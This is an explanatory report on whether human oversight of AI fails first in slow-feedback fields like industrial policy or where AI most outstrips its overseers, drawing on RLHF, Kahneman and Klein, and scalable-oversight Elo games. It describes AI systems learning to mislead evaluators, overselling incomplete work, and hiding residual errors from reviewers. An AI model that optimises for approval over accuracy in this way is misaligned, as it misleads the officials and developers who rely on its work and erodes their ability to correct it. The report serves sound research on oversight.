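# Does oversight of AI fail first where feedback is slowest or where AI is strongest?

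## What it means for oversight to fail in one domain before another

Oversight of an AI system means people, with or without AI help, judging its work well enough to train it, correct it or decide whether to rely on it. People do this separately in each field, and there is no reason to expect oversight to hold up equally well in all of them. Mathematicians may still catch a system's mistakes in a proof when finance ministers can no longer tell whether its tax advice is better than their own staff's, or the reverse could happen. People who expect AI systems to surpass their overseers disagree about which will happen first.

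### How people oversee AI systems

Developers build human judgement into language models mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic method, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the reward model.

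The reward model assigns each answer *y* to a request *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which the chance that people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so equal scores mean an even chance. If six in ten raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer about 0.41 higher (ln(0.6/0.4)), and training pushes the system towards answers of that kind. The formula does not distinguish preferences based on knowledge from those based on style. Lambert accordingly treats the reward as at best a proxy for what developers want.

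People keep judging AI output after training, whenever a programmer accepts a patch or an official acts on a memo. The danger here is misplaced trust. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that evaluators who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

In both settings, people can grade work by outcome or by judgement. Grading by outcome means scoring work by what happened when someone tested it or acted on it. Grading by judgement means scoring it by how good it looks to an evaluator before any outcome is known. RLHF relies on judgement. Lambert distinguishes it from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method for domains where developers can verify the answer. A grader needs very little understanding of the work to grade it by outcome. As the alignment researcher Jan Leike pointed out in a talk (Leike 2023, in *Supervising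 AI on Hard Tasks*), you don't have to understand a chess player's strategy to see who won.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which uses tasks from 44 occupations, is an example of careful grading by judgement. Professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average, but did not wait to see how the work fared with a client. They agreed with one another 71% of the time. This doesn't measure their accuracy, because graders who share a bias can agree and still be wrong. Even if two graders each pick the better piece independently with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 71% agreement fits a *p* of about 0.82 or about 0.18 equally well.

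### When oversight has failed

Oversight fails in a domain when overseers can no longer reliably tell better work from worse. Researchers can measure this by giving overseers pairs of answers and counting how often they pick the better one. Overseers who pick it half the time do no better than chance. If they pick it less than half the time, oversight does harm, because training on their choices rewards the worse answer more often than the better one. The cut-off for "reliably" has to be above half, and how far above depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Oversight fails in one domain before another if the overseers' score in the first domain drops below the cut-off at an earlier generation of AI systems.

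Measuring how well overseers judge answers requires knowing which answer is better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used questions and programming problems with known answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, using a reference passage and the system's own argument. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. This method measures overseers well, but only on tasks with an answer key, which could be graded by outcome anyway.

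Leike described the problem as a conflict between three requirements: the tasks should be real, they should be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and there should be some ground truth that settles whether an answer was right. His workaround was to take a genuine answer, plant a subtle flaw in it, and show each evaluator, at random, either the original or the flawed version. The experimenters then need to know only that their change made the answer worse, not what the correct answer is. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot the tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this was an open problem. The method is also limited in domains where feedback is slow. An experimenter can plant a wrong figure in a ten-year economic plan, but planting a strategic mistake requires already knowing which strategies are mistaken.

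Feedback delay is the time between giving an answer and learning whether it was right. Capability lead is how far an AI system's skill in a domain exceeds that of the people or systems overseeing it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker "Guard" and a stronger "Houdini" and expresses the lead as a gap in Elo, a rating based on wins and losses that is used in chess. It separates the gap in general ability from the gap in the particular domain, and the Guard's chance of winning falls as the domain gap widens. A domain can have a large lead and a short delay, as in chess, where engines are far stronger than every human player and feedback on a game arrives within hours.

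### Four tasks

Four tasks will serve as fixed examples.

| Task | When the truth arrives | Who can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a machine-checkable proof | Usually within minutes | A proof-checking program, and anyone who can read its result |
| A software patch | Within minutes for whatever the tests cover, months later for the rest | The tests, then the maintainers of the code |
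| A forecast for next quarter | When the quarter ends | Anyone, as to the event; only someone with a long record of forecasts, as to the forecaster's skill |
| A ten-year industrial policy | After ten years in part, perhaps never in full | Statisticians, as to the targets; nobody whom all sides accept, as to success |

Theorems are the clearest case because software can check their proofs. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, comes with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, and judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

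A software patch can pass automated tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared code base.) The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after comments, as a human contributor would, so the figure does not mark the limit of what they could do.

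METR also had maintainers review 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. They rated around 85% of these patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so the disagreement was mostly about final improvements. Some of it may come from the artificial setting, where the issues were old and maintainers had no automated checks to rely on. Still, when experts reject about a third of the work their own projects once accepted, their judgment is only a rough proxy for the truth.

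Made in China 2025, which Beijing launched in 2015 to upgrade ten manufacturing sectors, is a real example of such an industrial policy, and its ten years are up. An advisory body published more than 250 specific targets for it. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, concluded in *Made in China 2025* (2025) that China had broadly met its goals in half of the sectors. They compared their findings with six other evaluations. The office of then-Senator Marco Rubio had found world leadership or substantial progress in every sector except agricultural machinery. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China had found technological leadership in three. Journalists at the South China Morning Post had counted 86% of the targets as met.

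### Why feedback goes missing

The graders still disagree about the policy after ten years, so slow feedback alone doesn't explain why it is hard to grade. Slowness is one of at least five reasons why feedback can be missing.

Feedback may arrive late. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a sentence ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), but researchers would need years to assess it.

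Checking may take a lot of work. Wei notes that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, even though the facts can all be looked up today. GDPval's experts likewise spent more than an hour on each comparison.

Feedback can be noisy even when it arrives on time. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. The usual measure of forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.09. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.49. The worse forecaster therefore gets the better score on a single question 60% of the time. It takes a long run of such questions for the first forecaster to reliably get the better average, 0.24 against 0.25.

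Or there may be no way to see what would have happened otherwise. The Commission's staff judged that China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before the plan began, and China met most of its targets in both. Later measurements of ships or transformers cannot show how much of that the plan caused, because there is no China without the plan to compare them with.

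Finally, people may disagree about what counts as success. Wire China, a news outlet, counted robotics among the plan's successes because Chinese factories had installed so many robots. The Commission's staff called the result mixed because Chinese firms held 52% of the home market, short of the 70% target. Both used accurate numbers. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, credits the plan with large industrial gains but weighs these against stagnant productivity growth, a slowing economy and waste from duplicated projects. Whether those problems should count in the verdict depends on what the policy was for. Beijing might have had the best claim to settle that, but it has published no official assessment, according to the South China Morning Post.

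Writers on AI evaluation often call much of this "fuzzy". In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the word to tasks without clear criteria of success, on which competent experts may disagree. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes two reasons a task can be fuzzy: the goal is unclear, or the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. More time or money may help with the checking, but they won't clarify an unclear goal.

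If an overseer could see every result immediately, the delay would disappear but the other four obstacles would remain. A prediction of who will win an election eight years away is hard to check almost entirely because the feedback is late. Judging whether a poem is beautiful involves no delay, but *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) excludes such tasks because they have no objective standard. Wei lists five things that make a task easy to train on: agreement on what counts as a good solution, fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Only one of the five concerns speed, and Wei sets it at a few seconds, so even the quarterly forecast is far too slow.

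The obstacles tend to occur together. A ten-year policy faces all five, and on the day a government must decide, it is almost impossible to grade the policy reliably in the time available, whether by outcomes or by judgement. So someone could correctly predict that oversight will fail early in strategy and policy but be wrong that delay is the cause. The cause matters for remedies, because waiting longer solves only the delay.

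### The jagged profile and the two answers

AI skill is uneven across domains, far above people in some and below them in others, a pattern called the jagged profile. The usual explanation is feedback. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argues that a system can practise a task when it can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Tasks like this, such as mathematics and code, therefore improve quickly, possibly past the best human experts, while creative and strategic work lags. Wei expects the same pattern for the same reason. Both argue from how training works, not from measurements, and the profile also changes over time. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to twelve models released over three years. The models improved steadily, but the earliest attempts were so far off that a pass-or-fail check would have had nothing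 to grade. One task is thin evidence, but it is reason enough not to assume that AI will still be bad at something next year because it is bad at it now. If Karpathy and Wei are broadly right, AI gains its largest lead where feedback is fastest, so slow feedback and AI strength, the two candidate causes of oversight failure, would make oversight fail first at opposite ends of the profile.

One view is that oversight fails first where feedback is slowest, in strategy, policy and long-range forecasting. Human experts in these fields have had few clear outcomes to learn from, so their judgement is already weak, and even a small capability lead can leave them unable to detect an AI system's errors.

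The rival answer is that oversight fails first where AI is furthest ahead of its overseers, currently in fields such as mathematics and software. Proof checkers and tests still catch the errors they cover, but people can't judge the rest of the work once they can no longer follow it.

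## The case that slow feedback decides where oversight fails first

The view that oversight fails first where feedback is slowest starts from the overseers and not from the AI systems. The reasoning goes like this:

1. People learn to judge a kind of work well only if the work follows regular patterns and they find out, promptly and clearly, when they have judged it wrongly.
2. Strategy, policy and long-range forecasting rarely give people that kind of feedback.
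3. So the officials and analysts who would oversee AI systems in these fields were never reliable judges of advice, whoever wrote it.
4. Developers who train a system on these people's approval reward advice that looks good to them, whether or not it is good.
5. No later event exposes the difference in time to correct the system or undo the decision.

If all of this is right, oversight can fail in these fields even when the AI system is no more capable than its overseers. Overseers will notice when a coding system at their own level writes patches that fail tests, but they could go on approving bad advice from a strategy system at that level for ten years.

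Decades of psychological research on how people acquire good judgement support the claims about overseers, but the claims about training on approval and late correction rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

### When people learn to judge well

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two requirements for developing reliable intuition. The environment must have "validity", meaning stable relationships between cues that people can observe and what happens next. People must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and unambiguous. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose intuition works, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had run experiments in which intuition goes wrong. They agreed on these requirements after several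 years of comparing notes.

Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" treats skilled intuition as a form of recognition. Fire commanders in Klein's early research usually considered only one course of action, the one that a decade or more of fires had taught them to associate with the scene. They imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Some of the signs they used had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses can learn these signs because test results soon show whether their hunches were right.

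Kahneman and Klein also draw on a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether experience had produced skill. He found skill in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some parts of their job and bad at others. An auditor may be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud.

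Shanteau's lists support the general idea that skill depends on the learning environment, but they don't show that delay is the part that matters. An admissions officer waits years to learn how a student turned out. A stockbroker learns within a day whether a share went up, and still doesn't improve, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

Feedback can also be quick and teach the wrong thing. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such learning environments "wicked", as opposed to "kind" ones, where feedback is plentiful and accurate. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, a ministry that subsidises the firms its adviser picked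 and then watches them grow learns very little about whether the adviser picks well.

### Strategy, policy and long-range forecasting

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the study most relevant to these fields. Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events. According to Kahneman and Klein, it was clear after about fifteen years that these highly educated and experienced people forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. If expertise adds nothing to long-range forecasting, an overseer's credentials are no reason to trust their verdict on an AI system's forecast.

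But Kahneman and Klein attribute the result to the task itself rather than to slow feedback. They think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody could say how.

If long-range political forecasting is impossible, faster feedback wouldn't have made the experts any better at it, and an AI system won't be any better either. Overseers who can't tell a good fifty-year forecast from a bad one then lose little by it, because there are no good ones to miss, though they might still lose a lot by believing a forecast. Slow feedback does the most damage in fields where some choices are better than others but people rarely learn which. Kahneman and Klein's examples suggest that such fields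 are possible. They class warfare with poker as highly uncertain but also highly valid, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. But a poker player sees thousands of hands, far more than the number of wars any general fights. A ten-year industrial policy is probably more like warfare than like long-range political forecasting. There are better and worse answers to whether a country should build its power grid before its battery factories, but a minister might face that question only once.

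The conclusion about overseers goes beyond Tetlock's result in a second way. He tested whether experts could make good forecasts, but overseers only have to recognise good work by someone else, which is often easier. Kahneman and Klein mention that weaker chess players could see that a star player's idea was right once someone had led them through it. They also describe a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find "sky", but everyone accepts it on hearing it. So a minister who could never have devised a good strategy might still recognise one. However, both examples come from settings with firm regularities, and it would be optimistic to assume that strategies work the same way. "Never reliable judges" is best read as a plausible extrapolation from the forecasting result.

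There is better evidence that overseers in slow fields are unlikely to know how weak their judgement is. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school sent back statistics showing that his unit's assessments had negligible value, yet he still felt sure that he understood each candidate. He later named this the illusion of validity. Professionals are especially prone to it when they get good feedback on one part of their work and carry the confidence over to another. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts hear back often about their short-term calls, while the feedback on their long-term judgements is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Engineers and weather forecasters, who face clear feedback and direct consequences, typically refuse to give opinions outside their competence. An overseer with that habit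 would decline to sign off on advice he couldn't assess, whereas one who felt sure of his judgement would approve it.

### Why approval is a poor substitute

Unreliable overseers can still train a system well if their mistakes are random, because training can average them out. Suppose each of 101 raters independently has a 55% chance of picking the better of two memos. The majority will pick the better one about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will pick the *worse* one about 84% of the time. So the argument has to be that overseers in fields with slow feedback tend to make the same mistakes, not just many mistakes.

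Much of the error in human judgement is inconsistency, as a 1970 study by Goldberg showed. He had 29 clinicians use personality-test profiles to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a model applies the same weights every time. A reward model is also a model of its raters, and it could well be more consistent than they are, but it can't remove a bias that they share.

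Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call fuzzy tasks "hard-to-supervise" when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are much easier to supervise. A bus is hard to define, for example, but people reliably recognise buses in pictures, so a developer can train a system on their answers.

There are two reasons to expect people's judgement of strategy to be systematically flawed. First, according to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how coherent the information is rather than how good it is, so flimsy but repetitive evidence can be very convincing. Second, people faced with a hard question tend to answer an easier one without noticing. When told that a student read fluently at the age of four and asked to guess her university grades, most people choose a grade about as impressive as the early reading, although the two are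 only weakly related. Similarly, an official who has to say whether a ten-year plan will work may instead judge whether it is thorough and coherent. Where outcomes arrive quickly, officials have a chance to find out that thorough plans fail too, but they may still not learn from them. Kahneman and Klein cite baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to how a player looked.

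Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an influential account of what happens when a powerful training process meets judges like these. He starts from the claim that trial and error works for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. But trial and error isn't enough to help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. The person helping him would have to understand what they were doing and why it would turn out well. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and improving how satisfied people say they are versus helping them live well. The easily measured goals are already easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap by searching through far more strategies than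 people could try.

In a field with slow feedback, it may take ten years to learn whether a memo's advice was right, but the reader's approval comes the same afternoon. Training on that approval gives the system fast, plentiful feedback on persuading its reader and none on being right. The system still improves, but at persuasion rather than accuracy.

Not all of Christiano's pairs contrast fast feedback with slow feedback, though. Police can count reported crimes every month, but the count measures the wrong thing, and waiting longer wouldn't fix it. He was also describing what would happen if people fail to solve "intent alignment", roughly the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want, rather than predicting which fields fail first. In the discussion under the post, he said his median outcome was that people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also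 expected them to cope for a while by noticing when a measure had gone wrong and improving it. The researcher Carl Shulman went further, replying that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and largely undo the earlier manipulation.

The mechanism also weakens the claim that oversight can fail when AI has no lead at all. A system that writes obviously poor memos won't win approval. To get bad advice past a minister, it doesn't need a lead in economics or strategy, but it does need some skill at writing what ministers like, and feedback on that skill is very fast.

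### Why later events may not correct the error

In many fields, people eventually correct bad judgements by continuing to test and revise them. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Testing and revising works less well in fields such as psychology, where researchers find it harder to verify a hypothesis with confidence.

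Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with alignment research, the work of making sure that AI systems have the goals their developers intend. Some developers plan to hand much of this research to AI systems. Each generation would help produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of how likely it is to be covertly pursuing its own goals. If the assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, so the system that does the research has to get the hard judgements right the first time.

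Developers could try two ways of training an AI to do a hard task that people can't grade. They could train it on related tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over, but they would have to grade the hard task to check whether it had. Or they could break the hard task into easier parts and have people judge those. Some parts will still require difficult judgement, such as how much a particular experiment shows about a different system. Someone also has to combine the answers, and the result can be wrong if the answers share a hidden assumption. For example, ten papers that each conclude a system is safe are much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

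This carries over only partly to policy. The main obstacle in alignment is that learning from failure is too dangerous, not that it is slow. A government, by contrast, can usually revise an industrial plan in its third year, and a poor plan is rarely fatal. Foreign policy is a closer match. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that states can't test a system by trying it out in a crisis, where mistakes may be irreversible, and that they are reluctant to admit mistakes.

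Pozniak and Sania, both at Harvard's Belfer Center, find that foreign policy is hard to grade for the same reasons as the industrial plan. Results come late, no one can see what the alternative would have produced, and people disagree about what counts as success. In foreign policy, states also misrepresent their intentions and actions to one another, which makes it harder to know what happened even afterwards, and faster results would not remove that obstacle.

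They also measured how much research has been published on evaluating AI in this field. They screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, for terms related to AI, evaluation and statecraft, then examined the 1,370 most promising. They found 12 relevant papers, about 0.015% of the total. Five dealt with real-world statecraft, on subjects such as how language models and human experts differ in wargames, or whether models favour one side in territorial disputes. The other seven used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy* and the video game *Civilization*. To check their filter, they looked at 500 records it would have thrown out and found none that it should have kept.

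The percentage isn't very informative, since most AI papers have nothing to do with any one profession, and Pozniak and Sania give no comparable figure for law or medicine. They also acknowledge that governments and their suppliers may have classified evaluations. Still, twelve public papers in about eight years, most of them about games, is very little for a field where AI systems are already in use. Few researchers have published tests of whether this advice is good, but that doesn't show that officials couldn't judge it. Pozniak and Sania think evaluators can make progress without waiting for outcomes by checking the steps of the work, such as whether a memo cites its evidence accurately.

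### Was anyone ever able to grade this advice?

An obvious objection is that societies have lived with this problem for as long as they have had advisers. Governments took advice on strategy long before AI systems existed to give it, and they couldn't grade that advice either, just as the experts Tetlock studied were human. If overseers in these fields never could tell better work from worse, then AI hasn't caused anything to fail.

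The objection is partly right. Oversight never worked well in fields with slow feedback, so the prediction that it will fail *first* there is partly true by default and a poor guide to what AI will change. Bowkis and colleagues concede a similar point about alignment research, where human work also contains undetected errors. They reply that AI makes the errors harder to find, and three of their reasons apply fairly directly to policy advice.

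The first is volume. AI systems can produce far more work than people can, so their output contains more errors in total, and reviewers have less time for each piece. An office that used to receive one long strategy paper a month could commission forty in an afternoon. Kahneman and Klein add that people tend to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Volume can also help, since a system that makes thousands of short-range forecasts soon builds a record that people can score, which few human advisers ever do.

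Training also optimises AI systems for approval. Human advisers learn to say what their clients want to hear too, but a consultant learns from perhaps a few dozen clients over a career, while developers can train a system on a vast number of comparisons. Imagine that a system's memos contain 100 errors and that reviewers catch 80 of them. Training removes the errors that reviewers penalise. In the extreme case, the next version makes only the other 20, and the reviewers catch none. The advice is much better, but the reviewers have become useless as a check on it. They will probably also trust it more, since they no longer find anything wrong. Real training is much less clean, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to push in this direction, concentrating the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. They cite signs of trouble in current systems, including Ryan Greenblatt's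 observations of AI systems overselling incomplete work.

The last reason is that advisers who rely on the same AI system tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a government consults nine advisers who each have a 30% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If all nine pass on the same AI system's answer, they are wrong together 30% of the time, and their agreement makes the answer look safer than it is. Human advisers are not independent either, since they go to the same universities and read the same newspapers, so a human panel's error rate lies somewhere in between. Pozniak and Sania worry that ministries and allied governments that buy from the same few suppliers could all make the same mistake at once. Buying from different suppliers would help, but not if the suppliers' raters all overrate the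 same kind of memo.

Bowkis and colleagues give two more reasons: AI systems may make mistakes unlike any that people make, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. The second is a consequence of capability lead, so it supports the rival answer at least as much as this one. Volume and correlation require no lead, and optimisation for approval requires only a system that has learned what its readers like.

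The reply gives a persuasive account of why an old weakness could become more dangerous. But it only proposes mechanisms, worked out mainly for alignment research, and applying them to ministries is an inference. In a direct test, the same officials would judge strategic advice from people and from AI systems, and researchers would need an independent way to know which advice was better. That would be hard to find, because the quality of strategic advice is difficult to judge, which is also why the officials need help.

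## The case that AI's lead over its overseers decides it

The rival view starts from the gap in ability between an AI system and the people who judge its work. The argument has five steps:

1. An overseer who is as capable as the system in some field can follow its reasoning and find mistakes in it, even if nobody will see the outcome for years.
2. Overseers lose this ability when the work becomes too complex for them to follow, or its errors too subtle for them to notice.
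3. The further a system moves ahead of its overseers, the more of its work will be like that.
4. AI systems are further ahead of people in some fields than in others.
5. So overseers will lose the ability to judge AI work first in the fields where the lead is largest.

On this view, delay does no harm by itself. If a system writes industrial policy about as well as a ministry's economists, they can oversee it as they oversee each other, by reading the argument and looking for flaws. But maintainers will struggle to judge the work of a system that writes software far better than they do, even though tests finish within minutes, because the tests cover only part of what they care about.

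Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues along these lines in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He writes that one of the two main difficulties of alignment is overseeing systems smarter than you are. He thinks overseeing less capable systems shouldn't be that hard, because a person can read the transcript, see the problem and fix it. With a smarter system, the overseer can't rely on this. Hubinger doesn't compare fields, so the last two steps of the argument go beyond what he claims.

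He also uses "ground truth" more loosely than this report does. For him, overseers have ground truth whenever they can read a transcript and tell whether something in it is wrong. A transcript can show whether the system cheated on a test, but not whether a tariff will create a domestic industry. His claim that weaker systems are easy to oversee is therefore much more convincing for bad behaviour than for bad advice.

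### What an equal overseer can check

Some evidence suggests that people can train AI systems well by judging their reasoning. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on each step of a model's reasoning worked significantly better for mathematics than feedback on final answers alone. But steps in a policy argument, unlike most steps in a mathematical solution, often aren't simply valid or invalid.

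Still, an equally able overseer can check much of a policy argument without waiting ten years for the outcome. Suppose a memo recommends that a country build its power grid before its battery factories. It might rely on a forecast of electricity demand, some construction costs, and the inference that factories without reliable power would stand idle. Another economist can look up the costs, test whether the conclusion still holds if demand grows half as fast, and ask why the memo ignores imported electricity.

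However, the economist won't catch a false claim in the memo if she believes it too. If the whole profession overestimates how quickly countries can train engineers, the timetable will look reasonable to her. Bowkis and colleagues raise this objection about tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, since approval there does not indicate correctness. Tetlock's forecasting results suggest the same.

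A defender of the lead view could reply that a system with the same blind spots as its overseers can't see the mistake either, so it can't knowingly pass off a bad timetable as a good one. The ministry would then be no worse off than when its own staff wrote the memos. This seems right but incomplete. Training on approval can still push a system towards memos that confirm its readers' false beliefs, even if the system doesn't "know" they are false. The ministry could also be no worse off than before and still be unable to tell better advice from worse. An overseer as capable as the system can find mistakes in reasoning without seeing outcomes, but can't reliably find false beliefs about the world that they both hold.

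### When work becomes too hard to follow

Code is the usual example of work that an overseer can't reliably evaluate. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant answered questions about it honestly.

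A million lines would be hard to review even if they were simple. Hubinger separates the problem of volume from the problem of difficulty. He says that some transcripts are already so long that reviewers benefit from AI help, but only because the system is "doing a lot of stuff", not because any of it is too difficult for them. More reviewers or more time would solve the problem of volume, but might never be enough when the work relies on ideas the reviewers can't grasp.

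A lead doesn't automatically produce work of this kind. A system might outperform people because it is faster, knows more facts or makes fewer mistakes, while every step it takes remains easy to follow. A proof that took years to find can be read in an afternoon. So the third step of the argument holds only if the system reaches its results by methods that its overseers can't learn to follow in the time they have.

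AI systems could plausibly come to find solutions that people cannot understand, because training that rewards only working solutions does not favor the understandable ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had teams of AI agents look for better ways to train models. The researchers have understood the agents' ideas so far, and checking those ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have. But they expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually if developers reward only outcomes. They suggest also training systems to produce work that people can understand, which would presumably reduce performance if the best solution is hard to explain.

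Oversight may fail first where AI is strongest, even if feedback there is fast. Fast feedback lets developers train on outcomes, which can take a system beyond its overseers' understanding. When the outcome measure misses something, such as whether a program will be easy to maintain, the overseers can no longer judge it themselves.

### Whether this has happened yet

Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that AI had "not really" outstripped its overseers. Anthropic's staff could still understand what their models were doing by reviewing it directly, and the company's alignment training still relied heavily on that review. Developers have since released stronger models, which this assessment doesn't cover.

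Others at Anthropic and elsewhere have mostly agreed with him. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, says in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman and people can read and understand their outputs. When that changes, he expects improving a model to feel like raising its score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. In a Transformer news article, *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Hubinger agrees with Leike that nobody has yet seen how well current methods work on systems smarter than people.

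*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that AI has arguably already passed the level at which reliable human supervision can keep it safe, but counts it as good news that developers can still improve alignment. Its disagreement with the view that the problem still lies ahead may be smaller than it looks, because developers could be able to understand any transcript they choose to read while reading far too few to guarantee safety. UK AISI, the government institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode. That supports the expectation that oversight will get worse, but doesn't show which fields it will fail in first.

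Leike also says there has been little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which fits the lead view badly. If models aren't superhuman yet and people can read everything they write, a large lead can't be what makes these tasks hard to supervise today. On the slow-feedback view, the tasks are hard to supervise because people were never good judges of such work.

### Putting numbers on the lead

Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark tried to measure how oversight changes as the lead grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they had language models play games in which a Houdini tries to get something past a Guard. They recorded how often each model won in each role against each of the others, and fitted two Elo scores to every model, one as Guard (*E*_G) and one as Houdini (*E*_H). The chance that the Guard wins is

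*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

If the scores are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard wins 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 24% of the time. If the lead is 400 points, the Guard wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9% of the time.

This formula is true almost by definition, because the scores come from the win rates and a Guard that loses more often gets a lower score. It therefore doesn't prove that the lead decides whether oversight works. The experiments can show how winning these games depends on the models' general capability, which is measured separately.

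For general capability, the MIT group used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. They propose that general ability *g* turns into skill at a particular game in three phases:

- Below some minimum *g*₁, the model is too weak to play and its skill stays at a floor, *E*₁.
- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line: *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁).
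- Above *g*₂, the model has mastered the game and its skill stays at a ceiling, *E*₂.

The slope α is how many points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability. A toddler playing chess is in the first phase, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw, are in the last phase.

The researchers tested the idea on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The perfect strategy is to reach 1, 6, 11 and 16, because whatever your opponent adds next, you can add enough to make the two moves total five. The researchers asked models of different strengths to write programs that play the game, then had the programs compete. Skill at the game was flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and flattened again once models had found the strategy, although some of the weaker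 models strayed from this pattern.

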